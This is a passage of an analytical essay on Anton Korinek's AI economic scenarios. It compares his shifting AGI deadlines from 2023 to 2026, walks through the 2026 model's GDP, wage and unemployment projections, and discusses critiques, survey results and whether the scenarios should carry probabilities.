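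Poor measurement could explain part of the miss. In the same talk, Korinek said that GDP statistics would capture AI's productivity gains "very badly" because they value much cognitive work by what workers are paid for it. For example, AI had made him more productive, but his salary had not risen. This problem could hide a productivity gain but not a large rise in unemployment, which statisticians measure by asking people whether they have work.

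He overestimated how quickly AI's results would show up in the statistics, but this is only weak evidence against his broader views, since a median forecast should be too early about half the time. He did better on investment. He put the chance of an AI "mini winter", in which disappointing results led investors to pull back, at probably less than 20 percent over the same 12 months, and investment kept growing.

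### Why the quiet statistics fit several scenarios

Korinek and colleagues offer two explanations for why AI use is growing rapidly while its effects on the labor market are muted. AI's economic effects may be small, as in the business-as-usual scenario, or the economy may be at the very beginning of a much larger change. Their own scenarios for 2026 to 2030 diverge almost entirely after 2027.

A large change could be hard to see at first, partly because a small sector adds little to total growth even when it is growing fast. If the AI sector made up 0.1 percent of the economy and doubled every year while everything else grew by 2 percent, AI would add about 0.1 percentage points to growth in the first year, about 1.5 in the fifth and more than 5 in the seventh. Korinek expects the full effects to take several years to show up in growth rates even after AGI arrives. But the first few years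 would look the same in an ordinary technology boom, where the sector stopped doubling in year four.

To transform the economy, AI may also need abilities that benchmarks of single systems do not measure. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* that transformation depends on how well AI agents coordinate as well as on their individual skills. If they are right, the economy could change little for years and then quickly once agents can work together in large organizations. In a note on the essay, Imas predicts that effects will probably appear in wages before employment or market structure. If so, starting wages in occupations exposed to AI would be a good place to look for early effects, but the evidence there is mixed.

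Korinek's slides list the signs of an AI takeoff in a similar order. First, money, chips, talent and energy flow into the AI sector while its abilities improve rapidly. Faster progress in other sciences, falling pay for cognitive work and rapid economic growth come later. The readings for late 2026 match the early signs, but they would also match if investors were about to be disappointed.

The expert teams that Korinek wanted would have to turn such readings into probabilities. As a made-up example, suppose they judged that statistics showing as little change as those of late 2026 were 95 percent likely under business as usual, 90 percent likely under the baseline scenario, with AGI in 2043, and 40 percent likely under the aggressive scenario, with AGI by the end of 2028. Relative to business as usual, the odds of the baseline scenario would barely change, while those of the aggressive scenario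 would fall by more than half.

The aggressive scenario has a problem with its timing. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, wages collapse after about three years, which would be around the end of 2026. Practical obstacles to adoption could explain why this has not happened. But the essay's aggressive scenario includes AGI's effects on labor within five years, and the same obstacles make those effects less likely by the end of 2028.

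## How the scenarios changed from 2024 to 2026

Korinek restated his three scenarios with new dates in October 2024 and April 2025. In September 2026 he and four colleagues published a different set, which ends in 2030, does not reach AGI and has no probabilities. The new scenarios give far more detail about jobs and pay over the next few years, but they leave out the future that worried him most in 2023, in which machines can do all human work.

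### The deadlines moved with the calendar

In *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI*, a lecture at the Joint Vienna Institute, Korinek (2024) again gave each scenario a probability above 10 percent. The slide he showed in April 2025 has new ranges and no probabilities.

| Date | Aggressive AGI scenario | Baseline AGI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Within 5 years: by December 2028 | After 20 years: about December 2043 |
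| October 2024 | 3 to 5 years: October 2027 to October 2029 | Within 20 years: by October 2044 |
| April 2025 | 2 to 5 years: April 2027 to April 2030 | 10 to 20 years: April 2035 to April 2045 |

The essay and the 2025 slide both give the aggressive scenario a five-year limit, but the slide came 16 months after the essay, so its latest date is 16 months later. If Korinek had kept his original deadline, the slide would have read "within three years and eight months". A five-year limit that restarts with every talk never expires, so the scenario should be judged against the deadline Korinek set in 2023.

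Between the two talks, the earliest date for AGI moved from October 2027 to April 2027, so the wait shrank by a year although only six months had passed. This is a small change in a round number, but it fits the rest of the 2025 talk, which had a slide titled "crunch time" on what people should do if they knew AGI was two to three years away. The baseline scenario also became a range, which now covers AGI after 10 or 15 years. The scenarios still don't cover AGI arriving between April 2030 and April 2035.

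Some forecasters now expect the aggressive scenario, or something close to it, ahead of schedule. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Such AI would match the version of the aggressive scenario that Korinek gave the Senate, in which robots lag behind, and would arrive a year before his original deadline. They also expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development, as they want companies to do.

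Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, but said a speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance to an AI-driven speedup as large as the one they now infer. The group therefore relies heavily on one uncertain estimate. Its other extrapolations give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, though some of them rely on what AI developers report about themselves. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collects similar revisions by other forecasters and notes that there are many skeptics.

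Even if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, slow adoption could delay the effects on workers that Korinek's scenario includes.

### The 2026 model

Korinek now works for Anthropic, an AI developer with a stake in how people expect AI to affect the economy. In June 2025 he was advising the company without pay to keep his independence as a researcher, according to UVA Darden (2025), the business school where he teaches. He later took leave from the university to join Anthropic's economic research team, according to the company. He wrote the 2026 paper with four coauthors, including Charles Jones, an economist who studies how ideas drive growth. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company, published it. An AI developer benefits when people expect AI to be valuable and suffers when they expect mass unemployment, so it is hard to say which way the conflict of interest would bias the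 results. Readers can check the results because the equations are public and an online tool lets anyone change the main assumptions.

Korinek and colleagues divide jobs into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62 percent of US workers, and all others, such as construction and personal care. AI can take over or assist only cognitive tasks. Its effect on productivity depends on how much of the economy's work it can affect ($m$), how often people use it for that work ($d$) and how much it helps when they do ($a$, measured in logarithms). With workers earning 60 percent of income at the start, the gain is roughly

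$$0.6 \times m \times d \times a$$

In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30 percent of human work and people use it for 40 percent of that work, so it is involved in 12 percent of all human work. Multiplying this share by a gain of 0.45, which means 57 percent more output for the same cost, and by 0.6 gives a productivity increase of about 3 percent. GDP rises more, by 8.3 percent, mostly because higher returns attract investment that increases the capital stock by 13.8 percent.

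Two more assumptions determine how this affects workers: the share of AI use that replaces a person instead of assisting one, and the number of new human tasks for each automated task. The table shows GDP and wages relative to what they would have been without AI. Labor's share of income would then have been 60 percent and unemployment 3.8 percent.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
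|---|---|---|---|
| Human work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **GDP** | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| **GDP growth over the past year** | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| **Labor share** | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
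| **Average wage** | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| **Wage in cognitive occupations** | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| **Wage in other occupations** | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| **Unemployment, all workers** | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| **Unemployment, cognitive workers** | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI could affect 14 percent of human work and people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of the total. Korinek and colleagues base the first figure on how people use Anthropic's Claude models and the second mainly on a government survey of firms. AI's share of work would have to triple by 2030 to match the modest scenario, or grow more than twentyfold to match the extreme one.

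Unemployment rises because a laid-off software engineer can't quickly become an electrician, and because cognitive wages fall too slowly to keep everyone employed. Cognitive workers lose heavily however quickly wages are assumed to adjust, but that assumption, on which economists disagree, determines how much of the loss comes from lower pay and how much from lost jobs. If wages in the extreme scenario adjusted immediately, cognitive pay would fall by 42 percent and only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If they adjusted very slowly, cognitive pay would end up 2.8 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

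### A smaller share of a larger economy

Suppose the economy would have produced 100 without AI, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners of capital. In the extreme scenario it produces 132.4, and workers receive 45.2 percent of that, or 59.8 (Korinek and colleagues write this as 0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60). Total labor income barely changes, and the whole gain goes to owners of capital, whose income rises from 40 to about 73. The income of workers in cognitive occupations falls from about 37 to 26, while the income of other workers rises by almost the same amount.

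In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) took this as support for his argument that a falling labor share need not mean falling labor income, because workers can earn as much from a smaller share of a larger economy. He ran the model's code over a ten-year horizon and found that workers as a group would need compensation only in the modest scenario. AI's gain per task never grows in that scenario, so automation can take work from people without adding much output.

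Some groups can lose income even when the total holds steady. Keeping cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level in the extreme scenario would cost about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together. Korinek and colleagues say no government has made transfers on that scale in response to technological change. Tabarrok finds this too pessimistic. Retiring accountants don't need to retrain, and young people can choose nursing over accounting. Governments could also shift taxes from labor to consumption, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend. With a labor share of 45 percent, each dollar shifted would save workers 55 cents. Governments have also spent heavily on compensation before. US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain paid slaveowners about 5 percent of GDP after abolition.

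Tabarrok is right about shares and incomes, but his case that compensation would be manageable is weaker. Both of his precedents were temporary and well below 9 percent, whereas displaced workers would need support every year. A tax cut on labor would not help people without jobs, as he acknowledges, and it would also go to electricians whose pay had risen by a third. He concedes that retirement and career choice would do little by 2030. They would matter more over ten years, but his ten-year run also assumes that AI does not automate physical work in that time. Korinek and colleagues stopped at 2030 largely to avoid that assumption.

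### Why average wages rise this time

In Korinek and Suh's 2024 model, wages collapse because machines eventually do all work, leaving displaced workers no other jobs to move into. In the 2026 model, AI can never do 38 percent of human work, and that work becomes more valuable as cognitive work gets cheaper. Even in the extreme scenario, AI performs only about half of cognitive work by 2030, so the simulation ends well before AGI.

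The extreme scenario is therefore much milder than the aggressive scenario of 2023. None of the 2026 scenarios includes the outcome that Lifland and colleagues consider at least 35 percent likely. The rising average wage does not contradict the 2024 result, since the two models describe different stages of automation. Korinek has also become less definite about the later stage. In a review of research on full automation, Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages could rise or fall, depending on returns to scale, natural resources and the direction of technical change.

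The rise in average wages also depends on how easily the economy can add capital. When AI takes over work, firms want more computers and data centers. If suppliers can build them quickly, the cost of capital barely rises and workers get most of the productivity gain. If they can't, the owners of existing capital charge more for it. Korinek and colleagues derive an approximate rule that the change in the average wage equals $m \times d \times a$ minus two thirds of the percentage rise in the rental price of capital.

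The scenarios assume that a 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital increases the supply of capital by 3 percent. If the supply increased by only 1 percent, the rental price in the substantial scenario would rise by about 9 percent. Two thirds of that rise is 6 percent, which is more than the gain of 5.4 percent, so the average wage would fall.

| Extra capital per 1% higher rental price | Average wage, substantial | Average wage, extreme |
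|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.6% | −9.2% |
| 3% (the main assumption) | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| 6% | +3.7% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | +5.6% | +30.1% |

Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They chose it because investors worldwide finance computing capacity and builders can add more in a year or two. A lower number would make sense for anyone who expects shortages of chips or electricity to last, and that person could reasonably expect average wages to fall even if people still do the physical work. Compensation could then be much harder to afford than Tabarrok suggests. In one simulation, capital is scarce and AI is as useful as in the substantial scenario but as disruptive as in the extreme one. GDP rises by 7.2 percent, and compensating cognitive workers would use up 84 percent of the gain.

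### What Americans expect

In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it, how much time it will save, whether it will work alone and how long displaced workers will need to find new jobs. The median respondent expected AI to do six of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional by 2030. For the hardest task, a Nobel-level scientific discovery, 39 percent expected AI to make one by 2030 and 40 percent said it never would. About 30 percent thought AI would save no time, even on tasks suited to it.

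Korinek and colleagues then fed the answers into the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path and unemployment at 4.6 percent. The middle half of the GDP results ranged from 3 to 19 percent above that path. These figures come from the 3,259 people who answered every question, fewer than a third of the sample, and people who answered "not sure" may well hold different views. Respondents didn't predict GDP or unemployment themselves. The results are what the model implies if the public is right about AI, and most of the public has no special knowledge of where AI is going.

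### The missing feedback from research

The model's results could be too mild because it leaves out several forces. It assumes that layoffs do not reduce spending, so they cannot cause further layoffs. It also assumes no rapid progress in robotics, which would threaten the occupations whose pay rises most in the model. Another omission is the demand created by building data centers, which could raise GDP in the short run. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the web page that hosts the online tool, reports that some economists who reviewed a draft thought the modest scenario understated what was already visible in the data, while others considered the extreme one a "thought experiment".

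The largest disagreement may be over research. In the 2026 model, AI makes the economy richer, which increases research spending, but this adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which Korinek co-wrote, reaches a very different result. In a simple simulation where AI automates all software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors, growth accelerates to a singularity within six years, meaning that output in the model becomes infinite.

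A rough calculation shows how both results can follow from similar economics. Ideas get harder to find as they accumulate. With the numbers in the 2026 model, a 1 percent larger stock of ideas slows further progress by about 2.9 percent unless research increases. Growth therefore accelerates only if 1 percent more ideas leads to more than 2.9 percent more research. If an economy spends a fixed share of its income on research, becoming 1 percent richer raises research spending by only 1 percent, which is far too little. But if AI does the research, better software also means more and better researchers, and progress in one field speeds up others. Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive when these feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

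Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot produce such an explosion and call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound. They instead build any AI self-improvement into the assumed gain per task. The six-year figure depends on full automation of software research, so it isn't a forecast. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* also raises the possibility that a million AI researchers working at once would not make progress a million times faster. Someone who takes the feedback seriously should still expect that outcomes could exceed the extreme scenario.

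### Should the scenarios have odds?

Korinek and colleagues "attach no probabilities" to their scenarios, which they intend for comparing assumptions. Each scenario combines several numbers, and the chance that all of them are exactly right is practically zero. A probability would make sense only for a range of outcomes around each scenario, which the paper does not define. Readers who agree about AI's abilities but disagree about its adoption can also learn more by changing one assumption than by arguing over the odds of a whole scenario. Journalists would probably report any probability in the paper as Anthropic's official forecast.

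Leaving out the odds has drawbacks, however. Korinek and colleagues write that none of the three scenarios can be ruled out today, which could mean a 1 percent or a 90 percent chance of the extreme scenario. A government would prepare very differently in those two cases. In 2023 Korinek wanted expert teams to keep revising the probabilities. Stating odds also lets others judge the forecaster. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 around a 6 percent chance of coming true, but credits the company for making a prediction at all.

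Readers may also assign their own probabilities to the scenarios, and the choice of scenarios can influence those probabilities. Someone with no strong opinion might give each of the three a third. If the paper had split the extreme scenario into one with self-improving AI and one without, the same person might put half of the probability on extreme change without having learned anything about AI. The middle scenario can look like a sensible compromise just because it is in the middle, and a list that ends with the extreme scenario has no option for AGI before 2030. Wording affects estimates even when people aren't choosing among scenarios. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median date for full automation was 2047 when the question was about tasks and 2116 when it was about occupations.

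This problem would remain if Korinek and colleagues had published odds for the same three scenarios, because the choice of scenarios would have influenced their estimates too. They could avoid most of it by giving odds for the inputs instead, such as the chance that AI will have a part in more than 12 percent of human work by 2030. That estimate would not depend on how many scenarios the paper describes, and researchers could check it in 2030.
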